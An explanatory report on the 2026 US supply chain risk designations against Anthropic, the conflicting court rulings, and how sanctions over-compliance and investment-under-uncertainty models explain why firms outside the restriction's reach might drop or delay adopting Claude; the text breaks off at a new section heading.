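# How caution about a restricted AI vendor spreads to firms the restriction does not bind

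## Whom did the 2026 restrictions on Anthropic bind, and what was unclear?

In early 2026 the US government moved to exclude Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, from military work after a contract dispute. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded with a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems. The designation allows officials to exclude those products from covered contracts.

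The alarm reached well past the military's suppliers, even though many companies that use Claude have no part in military contracts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), more than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about the company and the repercussions of dealing with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a civilian agency. The judge did not record how many of the customers sold anything to the military, so the figure is evidence of alarm among customers in general but not strong evidence about any one group.

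A downstream adopter is a firm that uses an AI model, directly or through a product built on it, such as a hospital whose scheduling software runs on Claude. Legal distance is how far such a firm is from the contracts a restriction covers. A company that builds radar for the Air Force is closest, followed by its software supplier, then a company that sells only to civilian agencies, and finally a supermarket chain with no federal business. Over-compliance means giving up business that a legal restriction does not forbid, to stay clear of the restriction. The supermarket chain would over-comply if it dropped Claude because of the Pentagon's finding. De-risking means ending or refusing a whole class of business relationships instead of judging each one's risk, as when a bank closes the accounts of all its money-transfer clients.

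Whether a firm's retreat was over-compliance depends on what the law required at the time. For Anthropic's customers, the legal limits changed more than once in 2026, and for four weeks two social media posts described limits that did not match any statute.

### From a contract term to two lawsuits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the Northern District of California court, the dispute began that autumn in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and to let the Department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.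 Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Hegseth objected to any supplier setting such limits. On 9 January 2026 he ordered that "any lawful use" language be included in every Department contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but told its representatives that the Department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

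On the afternoon of the 27th President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate the company. He added that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal determination followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. Then the Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days. (The D.C. Circuit dates that order 6 March, the California court 5 March.)

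The Department's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company's terms amounted to an operational veto, that it could alter the model's guardrails and weights, and that it had turned hostile in the press. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made him worry that Anthropic might make its software stop working. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals court's opinion on the news site Bot Mutiny, connects the episode with Palantir, a defence software company, and with the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Department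 before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

Anthropic filed two court challenges on 9 March because the Department had invoked two statutes, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Lawfare explained in its coverage of the hearings. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction against both posts and the designation before her, but on 8 April a D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which tracks the docket, quotes the panel's reasoning that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" weighed less than judicial management of military AI supply during an active conflict. That comparison includes Anthropic's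 losses but leaves out any its customers and their suppliers might suffer.

### What the posts forbade and what the statutes allow

The restrictions came in four pieces, each with its own reach and its own fate in court.

| Restriction | Whom it addressed | What it barred | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology | A California injunction has blocked it since 26 March |
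| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every contractor, supplier or partner doing business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | The same injunction blocks it, and the government concedes that no statute supports it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Department and its suppliers of national security systems | Anthropic's products in those systems | Blocked since 26 March; Judge Lin ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
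| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Department and its contractors | Claude in the Department's information systems | In force; the D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. It lets the Secretary exclude a source from "covered systems", meaning information systems for purposes such as intelligence, command of forces, or weapons. He can use this power only against the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function into, or otherwise subvert such a system. The Department's regulations leave out equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract", which suggests that a defence firm's ordinary office software is not covered. Judge Lin found nothing in the section that lets the Secretary shut a company out of other agencies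 or order all defence contractors to stop working with it.

Section 4713 belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. Its definition of the risk has a list of verbs similar to the one in the older section 3252, but it refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary" and ends the list with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Most of the litigation in Washington was about those differences in wording. According to an analysis in Lawfare, FASCSA gives the company 30 days' notice, a chance to respond and review in the D.C. Circuit, while the section 3252 process takes place entirely inside the Pentagon. In Anthropic's case, the Department claimed urgency and skipped the advance notice. The same analysis found only one earlier public use of either power, a September 2025 order against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian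 ties, which was limited to contracts of the intelligence agencies. No court had interpreted either statute, and no American company was known to have received such a designation, so in March a contractor's lawyer had no precedent for how far the restriction on Anthropic went.

The government also gave inconsistent answers. Hegseth's post covered all commerce. The chief information officer's order covered "all" current and future contracts with the defence industry, and every Department system and network. In court, the Department's lawyers described something much narrower. They wrote that the section 3252 designation excluded Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor from procurements involving national security systems. They conceded that the ban on commercial activity had no statutory basis and asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it, since he lacked the authority.

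Judge Lin gave two reasons to doubt that a well-advised contractor could safely have ignored the post. First, at the hearing on the preliminary injunction, the government's counsel would not agree to an order against the ban and said that the Department "will take action as needed". Second, the Department has broad discretion over whom it hires, so it could enforce the post by "quietly declining" to give violators future contracts. A contractor who understood the law correctly could still lose business that way and would have trouble proving why.

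Anthropic treated the post as an order in force. It told the court that if the full restrictions stood, its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company seeking an injunction has reason to estimate its losses high, but Judge Lin noted that the government had not rebutted the estimate. The government pointed instead to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Judge Lin gave those reports little weight because they came after her injunction.

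### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied Anthropic the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty. She also held that the designation went beyond section 3252, because that law is aimed at "covert acts or hacks" and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is doing neither.

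Judge Lin based much of her reasoning on what officials did around the same time. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which presupposes that a company is essential to security. The day after the determination, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin also found procedural faults. The Department had given Congress no discussion of less intrusive measures, and Michael had written the risk assessment himself, although the Department's regulations called for one from the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The judgment does not oblige the Department to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Department is free to choose its AI vendor and may lawfully end its contracts with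 Anthropic.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they read "manipulate" a product to mean only to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and "deny" a function to mean to decline to grant it, so neither word requires a bad motive. They reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to decline certain tasks, which may deny the Department a function, and that the test concerns "what Anthropic does, not why". (CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court and dislikes this result.) *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped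 it from doing tasks that government users asked for.

The two courts also viewed the technology differently. Anthropic cannot access a model once it runs on the Department's systems, and a deployed model does not change by itself. Judge Lin considered that close to decisive, because the Department tests each new version and decides when to install it. The D.C. majority wrote that the Department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each of them behaves. Both descriptions are accurate. The disagreement is over whether the Department's testing would catch a change it did not want, and the government offered Judge Lin no evidence that the testing would miss one.

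The majority also accepted the breadth of the exclusion. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over a "granular inquiry" into every possible use of Claude by each prime contractor. By the definition above, this is very nearly de-risking by a government department, with a court's approval.

Both rulings can stand because each court ruled on a different designation. The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, but held that they do not control the 2018 law, which Congress assigned to the D.C. Circuit alone. Anthropic can therefore fall outside section 3252's definition of supply chain risk and inside the 2018 law's. The surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Department's systems, but it does not revive either post.

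The rulings are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution. They differ on why the same officials acted as they did in the same week. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The D.C. majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, and that the company's advocacy on AI safety was not a cause. This may be partly because Judge Lin was ruling on the posts themselves, including their references to "arrogance" and a "radical left" company, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the formal exclusion. The courts also disagreed about notice. Judge Lin considered a chance to respond afterwards too late. The D.C. majority held that the need for speed justified waiting until afterwards, and that any breach of the statute's notice rule was harmless, because the Department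 sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March and considered the company's reply before refusing to reconsider on 3 June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. At the argument in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her written dissent, she interpreted "manipulate" in light of the terms listed before it in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She added that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier must accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.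 Her argument has force, particularly since the majority's dictionary meanings would seem to fit almost any vendor that builds limits into its software and stands by them. The majority's best reply is that the government could lose a function at a critical moment whatever the vendor's motives.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Judge Lin's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later former CIA director Leon Panetta, a group of former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to grant the petition, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse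 (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. The California case is also unfinished. The government appealed the preliminary injunction in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

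### Who had to do what

The hardest question for a firm deciding whether to keep Claude was often what counted as using it. Trade associations of government contractors told Judge Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" for cases where work made with Anthropic's help was already embedded in their products. Suppose a programmer at a defence supplier wrote part of a navigation program with Claude in 2025. The program does not include Claude or send anything to Anthropic. Neither the posts nor the two statutes' definitions make clear whether the supplier had to rewrite it.

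Firms that relied on the press got different accounts of the rule. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported in April that the label stops the Department's contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. In September Stanciuc wrote that it bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, without limiting the bar to defence contracts. A defence contractor whose lawyers or accountants use Claude would be in breach only under the second account. Practice in the spring may have been looser than either. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an opinion piece critical of the designation, cited reports that the administration was letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude while Judge Lin's injunction stood. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the D.C. Circuit's April order "a resounding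 victory for military readiness", in a statement that Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reproduced. The head of one trade group told AP that the conflicting rulings were creating substantial business uncertainty.

Trump's post addressed agencies and gave no orders to private firms, but civilian agencies pass their rules on to their contractors. A State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used an Anthropic model. The FDA's parent department had announced that it was disabling Claude, so the partner that replaced Claude in its FDA work may have been doing what its customer wanted. Counting that switch as over-compliance would be a mistake without knowing what the FDA had asked for.

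The table shows where firms stood at each legal distance from the restrictions. The middle columns separate the four weeks before the California injunction from the period after it, because a firm that dropped Claude in early March faced different orders from one that dropped it in May. The rule typically reaches subcontractors through a flow-down clause, which a contractor must repeat in its contracts with its own suppliers.

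| Kind of firm | 27 February to 26 March | Since 26 March | What stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractor | Hegseth's post: end all commercial activity with Anthropic. From 3 March, the designations: keep Claude out of covered defence work | Keep Claude out of the Department's information systems, under section 4713 | Whether internal use unrelated to a defence contract counts; what to do with earlier work made with Claude's help; whether the Department would hold a lawful tie to Anthropic against a bidder |
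| Subcontractor | The same post, which named "suppliers", plus whatever the prime contractor's terms required | The same limit, for its part of the defence work | How far down the supply chain the limit runs; whether a third party's tool with Claude inside it counts |
| Other federal contractor | No direct order to the firm; some agencies told staff to remove Claude or pause work that used it | Nothing, while the injunction holds | Whether an appeal would bring the government-wide ban back; whether an agency's removal of Claude from its own systems extended to a contractor's tools |
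| No federal business | Nothing | Nothing | Whether a customer with defence contracts would ask it to drop Claude; whether using Claude would hurt a later bid for government work |

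## Why would a firm go further than the law requires?

Once the California injunction was in place, a supermarket chain could use Claude as it liked, and a defence contractor only had to keep it out of the Department's information systems. In the simplest economic model, both firms would keep all the profitable business that the law allows.

Lawyers and economists have studied why firms go further than the law requires most closely in economic sanctions, where a government names a foreign person or company and private firms must stop certain dealings with it. Verdier, in *Sanctions Overcompliance* (2023), calls firms that do exactly what the law requires "sanctions optimizers" and asks why so many firms behave differently. Like firms subject to sanctions, Anthropic's customers have to work out for themselves where the restriction ends. The comparison is imperfect because the penalties differ.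 A bank that breaches sanctions faces fines or prosecution, while a contractor that ignores a supply chain designation mainly risks its government contracts.

Banks can go further than sanctions require in several ways. A US bank may end all dealings with a Russian bank when the sanctions bar only correspondent accounts, through which one bank makes payments for another. It may drop a Russian bank that is not under sanctions because one of that bank's executives is under them. A European bank may also follow American sanctions that do not apply to it. A contractor that removes Claude from its marketing department is like the US bank that ends all dealings, while a supermarket chain that drops Claude is more like the European bank.

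### Six causes

Legal uncertainty is the most familiar cause on Verdier's list. In his example, an American equipment maker co-owns a company in Russia with a local partner who is not under sanctions. The joint company is Russian, so it may sell to sanctioned customers, but its chief executive is American and may not take part in those sales. She could leave them to colleagues, but US officials might not believe that the person running the company was uninvolved. The American parent also ships goods to the joint company, and some may end up in machines that sanctioned customers buy. Several US companies have dealt with such questions by leaving Russia, for instance by selling their stake to a competitor from a third country. The defence supplier whose programmer wrote navigation code with Claude was in a similar position, because its lawyers could argue either way about whether it had to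 do anything.

Even a firm that is sure what a restriction means may not know whether officials will enforce it, against whom, or how harshly. Verdier calls this enforcement uncertainty. In his best example, foreign banks removed the names of sanctioned parties from payment messages before sending them to American banks. They said that their own offices had already checked the payments and that they only wanted to prevent needless delays. US authorities treated the practice as evasion, and many of the banks paid large fines. Verdier concludes that keeping close to the legal limit can itself look suspicious. In another case, the Commerce Department fined FedEx for delivering packages that contained controlled goods, although FedEx said it could not know what was in the millions of packages it carries each day. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Department's position that ignorance was no defence.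 Judge Lin worried about a related risk, that the Pentagon could "quietly" pass over contractors that kept dealing with Anthropic. Such a penalty would be harder to contest than a fine.

Firms also act on restrictions they think may come later. The United States has tightened its sanctions on Russia many times since 2014, so a bank may cut off a Russian counterparty that is not yet on any list to avoid the risk of having to break contracts in a hurry. After Trump's post, a company that sold only to civilian agencies had a similar reason to act early, since a higher court could restore the government-wide ban.

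Jurisdictional uncertainty arises when several governments' rules apply to one transaction and it is unclear which prevails, so firms tend to follow the strictest. The United States also uses secondary sanctions, under which foreign firms not bound by the main sanctions can lose American business if they deal with a target. The European Union forbids its companies to obey some of these American rules. According to Verdier, some European companies therefore leave Iran or Cuba entirely and cite reputation or money-laundering risk, a practice known as "covert compliance". The US restrictions on Anthropic involved only one country, but a company selling to the Pentagon, the State Department and the FDA still had to reconcile several sets of instructions. Covert compliance also suggests that a firm's public explanation for leaving a vendor may not be the real one.

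Even a clear restriction can be too expensive to apply only where the law requires it. Banks may find that checking every payment linked to a risky country costs more than the payments earn, and refuse them all. A contractor could face the same problem with Claude, because it would have to find every product that contains the model and establish which of its projects involve each product. Banning the model across the company may be cheaper. Verdier adds that compliance staff have limited time and must judge risk broadly, so some prudence is part of any compliance programme and is hard to distinguish from excessive caution.

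Concern for reputation can drive firms away even when no rule exists. According to one widely used list, more than 1,200 companies left Russia after the 2022 invasion, including McDonald's, Hilton and Chanel, and in many cases sanctions did not require it. Van Essen's *Caught in the Middle* also lists ethics and public opinion among the causes of over-compliance with EU sanctions. Reputation may not have the same effect in Anthropic's case. Most people in Western countries condemned the invasion, but opinion on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was divided, so a consumer brand could have been criticized for either dropping or keeping Claude.

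### When does a small risk outweigh a useful vendor?

Verdier suggests that a firm compares the expected benefit of a transaction with the expected penalty. For an AI customer, let B be the yearly advantage of its present vendor over the next best one, p the chance it sees of suffering a penalty that year, and L the size of the penalty. The firm should keep the vendor if

B > p × L.

Suppose a defence contractor finds Claude worth $2 million a year more than the best alternative. Its managers think there is a 1 percent chance that using Claude in work the restriction does not cover will cost them military business worth $300 million. The expected loss is $3 million, which is more than Claude's advantage, so the contractor drops Claude even though it thinks the loss is very unlikely.

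The decision is sensitive to p. At 0.5 percent the expected penalty falls to $1.5 million and the contractor keeps Claude. The break-even point is about 0.67 percent, and no lawyer can estimate the chance of a quiet reprisal that precisely. According to Verdier, firms instead attach a rough estimate to a whole category of transactions, using a proxy such as the other party's nationality. If "anything involving Anthropic" becomes one such category, firms will drop harmless uses along with risky ones.

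A firm can also pay to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose the contractor spends $200,000 on legal advice and learns enough to lower p to 0.3 percent. Its expected penalty is then $900,000, and after legal fees it still gains $900,000 a year by keeping Claude. A small subcontractor that gets only $100,000 a year from Claude could not justify the same fees. Verdier, citing Kohl (2022), makes this point about sanctions in *Unilateral and Extraterritorial Sanctions Symposium*, writing that smaller firms may leave a market altogether because they lack the scale to make compliance profitable. Small firms could therefore be more cautious than large ones at the same legal distance from the restriction.

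Large firms may also have more reputation to lose. Preble and Early, in *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations*, point out that enforcement names and shames violators as well as fining them, and that big, well-known companies tend to have more at stake. L should therefore include lost reputation and management time as well as lost contracts.

Suppose a retailer with no federal business also gains $2 million a year from Claude. The government has no contract to withhold from it, and the restriction gives officials no other penalty to impose, so L is zero and p × L is zero whatever the retailer believes about p. Even if its managers saw a 1 percent chance of some unspecified reprisal, the damage would have to exceed $200 million before dropping Claude made sense. At a more realistic chance of one in ten thousand, it would have to exceed $20 billion.

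If a retailer that the restriction does not bind hesitates to use Anthropic's products, something other than a penalty under the present rule must explain it. Legal and enforcement uncertainty are unlikely explanations, because the retailer is clearly outside the rule's scope. It may expect the restriction to spread, plan to bid for government work, worry about its reputation, or doubt that Anthropic can maintain its service if Anthropic loses enough revenue. A customer with defence contracts might ask it to switch, or it might copy other firms. A retailer's retreat is much better evidence of these indirect causes than a contractor's, because fear of losing its contracts would be enough to explain why a contractor retreated.

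### How much caution does a vague rule produce?

Most firms have options between keeping a vendor and dropping it, such as removing it from some projects, keeping it away from certain data, or asking suppliers for written assurances. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled how much care a firm takes when it must act before it knows what a court will require. They found that uncertainty weakens a firm's reason to take care, because a careless firm may escape liability. But uncertainty also gives the firm a reason to do more than the law is likely to require, because each additional bit of care improves its chance of paying nothing.

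Calfee and Craswell let x stand for carelessness. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, restate the model with x as the firm's effort to comply, which is easier to follow. Let c(x) be the cost of caution x, and F(x) the probability that the legal standard turns out to be x or lower. The firm escapes if it has met the standard, so it pays the penalty L with probability 1 − F(x). It chooses x to minimise

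c(x) + (1 − F(x))L.

A firm normally minimizes its expected total cost by adding caution until a little more would cost as much as it saves in expected penalties, which is where c′(x) = f(x)L. Here c′(x) is the marginal cost of caution, L is the penalty, and f(x) is the probability density of the standard at x, or roughly the chance that a little more caution makes the difference between liability and safety.

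Suppose a firm's use of Claude is worth $2 million a year, and it gives up x percent of that use, starting with the least valuable. The cost is $200 × x², so giving up half costs $500,000 and giving up everything costs $2 million. The penalty for cutting less than the law requires is $1.5 million. If the firm knows that the law requires a cut of exactly 50 percent, it makes that cut, because $500,000 is less than $1.5 million. In the other rows of the table, the firm knows only that the required cut lies in a range centered on 50 percent, with every value in the range equally likely.

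| Cut the law may require | Expected penalty saved by each further point within the range | Cut the firm chooses | Remaining chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | No range | 50% | None |
| 45% to 55% | $150,000 | 55% | None |
| 25% to 75% | $30,000 | 75% | None |
| 0% to 100% | $15,000 | 37.5% | 62.5% |

When the uncertainty is modest, the firm goes to the top of the range, because the last point before 55 percent costs about $22,000 and saves $150,000. If the range is 25 to 75 percent, the firm still goes to the top, where one more point costs $30,000 and saves the same amount. When the standard could be anywhere, each point removes only 1 percent of the risk, which is worth $15,000. The firm then stops at 37.5 percent, below the middle of the range, and accepts that it will probably fall short of the standard and have to pay.

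Wide uncertainty has this effect only when the penalty is fairly small. With a penalty of $4 million or more, this firm would give up Claude entirely even in the last row. A contractor with $300 million at stake is far above that threshold. Calfee and Craswell conclude more generally that, other things equal, a large enough loss always produces over-compliance. They also show that a firm may over-comply even when courts are as likely to be too lenient as too harsh.

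Verdier cites two of their other articles, from 1984 and 1986, to support the view that legal uncertainty generally raises compliance above the official standard. Their 1985 paper supports a weaker claim, that uncertainty can push compliance either above or below the standard. The difference hardly matters for the firms closest to the Pentagon, because their potential losses are so large. But a firm with little government revenue could respond to the same vague rule by doing almost nothing.

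Whether a firm does more than the law requires depends on the form of the penalty as well as its size. Calfee and Craswell compare a rule that makes a violator pay for all the harm with one that makes it pay only for the harm beyond what the law allows. Under the second rule, a firm that falls slightly short pays very little, so it has no reason to leave a margin, and uncertainty leads only to too little care. Losing a contract is like the first rule, because a firm that overlooks one software tool may lose as much as a firm that ignores the standard. Contractors would have much less reason to leave a margin if the Department gave them time to remove the tool instead of ending the contract.

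Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, explains why a harsh penalty makes firms more cautious when the rule is unclear. If the rule is clear and courts make no errors, then in theory even an unlimited increase in the penalty won't make firms more careful, because complying already keeps them safe. Once there is some risk of error, every increase makes them more cautious. By this reasoning, Hegseth's threat to cut contractors off from military business would have caused much less over-compliance if contractors had known exactly which uses of Claude the restriction covered.

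All of this holds for firms that care only about average outcomes. Managers who dislike risk will go further, as Calfee and Craswell show in an appendix. But Baker and Raskolnikov add a qualification relevant to Verdier's account of enforcement. In their model, a firm that cares only about averages is indifferent to uncertainty about the inspection rate, as long as the average rate stays the same. A contractor that cannot tell whether its risk is 0.5 or 1.5 percent should act as if it were 1 percent. Vague enforcement therefore makes such a firm more cautious only if it raises the firm's average estimate.

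In Baker and Raskolnikov's model, vagueness about the rule itself is more harmful when officials pursue the worst offenders first. They cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Saying so in a survey didn't commit them to paying more, but the answer fits the complaints that contractors' trade associations made to Judge Lin about the lack of guidance.

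### The value of waiting

None of these models explains why a firm that faces no penalty might put off signing a contract. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) offers a better explanation. When a firm cannot undo an investment and expects to learn more soon, it may gain by waiting even if the investment looks profitable today. Under Bernanke's rule, the firm should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will soon prove to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

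Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building today is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The conventional advice to build whenever the expected return exceeds the cost would lead the firm to build too early. Pindyck notes that the uncertainty could just as well be about government policy.

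The retailer without federal business could be in this position. Say it is considering building Claude into its stock-ordering system, at a cost of $1 million that it cannot recover. The system will bring in $2 million if the restrictions stay as they are, but nothing if they spread so far that the retailer has to remove Claude. The retailer puts the chance of that at 30 percent and expects a court ruling in six months to settle the matter.

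- Building now is worth 70 percent of $2 million, minus the $1 million cost, or $400,000.
- Waiting loses $200,000 of revenue if the ruling is favourable but saves the whole $1 million if it is not. It is worth 70 percent of $800,000, or $560,000.

The retailer waits even though nobody has threatened it and building now would be profitable on average. Bernanke's rule also favors waiting, because delay costs $140,000 on average, less than the $300,000 expected loss from a 30 percent chance of wasting $1 million.

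Suppose the contract lets the retailer leave and recover $800,000 if a government restriction forces it to remove Claude. The most it can lose is then $200,000, and building now is worth $640,000, more than waiting. An exit right can therefore lead a firm to sign a deal it would otherwise put off. A short contract has a similar effect, because the firm commits less before the ruling. Fear of a penalty explains such terms less well, because a firm that thought using Claude today might bring a penalty would gain little from a right to leave next year.

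McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions it may be best to wait until an investment's benefits are twice its cost. Bernanke adds that only the possibility of bad news makes waiting worthwhile. Improving the best outcome without changing the bad ones does not make a firm more willing to commit now, because it waits to avoid a mistake. A vendor in Anthropic's position may therefore achieve more by limiting what customers would lose if the restriction spread than by promising them a better model.

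Waiting makes sense only if the uncertainty is likely to shrink soon. Anthropic's customers could expect court decisions within months, so they had a reason to pause that they would not have had in an indefinite political quarrel. In Bernanke's example, a cartel of energy exporters has just formed and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors may build nothing for a time, even though any machine would earn more than holding cash. If the cartel survives long enough to look permanent, they invest all their savings at once in energy-saving machines. So a pause can end without good news, once firms are confident about which situation they are in.

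The same reason to wait also discourages existing customers from leaving. A company that has already built Claude into its products would have to spend money to replace it, and might regret that after a favourable ruling. If waiting is the main motive, new deals should stall while most existing customers stay. But a firm that has not yet chosen a model can sign with one of Anthropic's competitors instead of pausing, and it gives up less by doing so if the competitor's model is a close substitute.

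### Is over-compliance a mistake?

Much of the writing on sanctions treats over-compliance as a fault, though critics disagree about who is to blame. Kohl objects that it cuts firms off from valuable, lawful business. Smith and Poplin (2023), in *Keeping Sanctions “Smart”*, fault government policy because Washington did not foresee how far companies would go, and the results have at times undermined its foreign policy goals. *Methinks Thou Dost Comply Too Much*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports growing concern at the Treasury that banks are avoiding legitimate transactions. Gordon (2025) blames the government's ambiguous and heavily enforced rules, but also argues that companies that respond by avoiding risk play a central part in causing or amplifying the harm.

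Verdier thinks the critics overstate the problem. In his view, firms that over-comply are behaving rationally, because they cannot know exactly what the law allows and finding out is expensive. Officials may also be rational to leave the rules vague. Writing precise guidance for every case takes resources, and firms with valuable deals at stake can already hire lawyers or ask the Treasury. Precise rules also show evaders what they can get away with, and sanctions evaders may have a state's intelligence services behind them. Verdier also mentions a less public-spirited possibility, that agencies favour vague rules because lawyers and consultants profit from them.

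Some commentators say that US officials deliberately keep rules ambiguous to encourage over-compliance. Verdier reports this claim without adopting it, but he says secondary sanctions are meant to make firms outside American jurisdiction cut their ties with sanctioned parties. The evidence on intent is mixed. Officials were reportedly surprised by how fast companies left Russia in 2022 and by the effects on food and energy markets. Verdier replies that sanctions on that scale against a major power had no recent precedent, so officials had to learn as they went.

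Verdier concludes that over-compliance is somewhat worrying, but less than most commentary suggests. The exception is harm to innocent third parties, which neither companies nor officials have enough reason to prevent. Völkerrechtsblog's *How (Over)Compliance by Private Actors Can Violate the Right to Health* (2023) describes patients in Iran with thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, who cannot get vital medicine because suppliers fear American fines. In December 2022 the Treasury widened its humanitarian exceptions and told banks they could rely on information gathered in the ordinary course of business. Verdier expects this to have a limited effect, because the new rules allow banks to process humanitarian payments but do not require them to, and many of these payments are too small to be worth the trouble. He suggests that governments might have to subsidise the banks' checks.

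Verdier's defence of vague rules applies only partly to the restrictions on Anthropic. His argument about evasion is weak here, because a contractor asking whether its accountants may use Claude is trying to obey the rule. He also distinguishes sanctions from controls on money laundering. Sanctions are meant to cause economic pain, so over-compliance may add to their intended effect, whereas closing an innocent customer's bank account does nothing to stop crime. The Department's stated aim was to protect military systems, and a supermarket that drops Claude does not make those systems safer. Judged by that aim, the supermarket's decision is closer to closing the innocent customer's account. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation suggests that officials also wanted to put commercial pressure on Anthropic, though the D.C. Circuit's account of their motives does not. If they did, each lost customer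 would have added to that pressure.

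## How does caution pass from one firm to the next?

A retailer with no government contracts may drop Claude because of another firm. A customer may ask it to, or its software supplier may switch models without consulting anyone.

### Contract clauses and declarations

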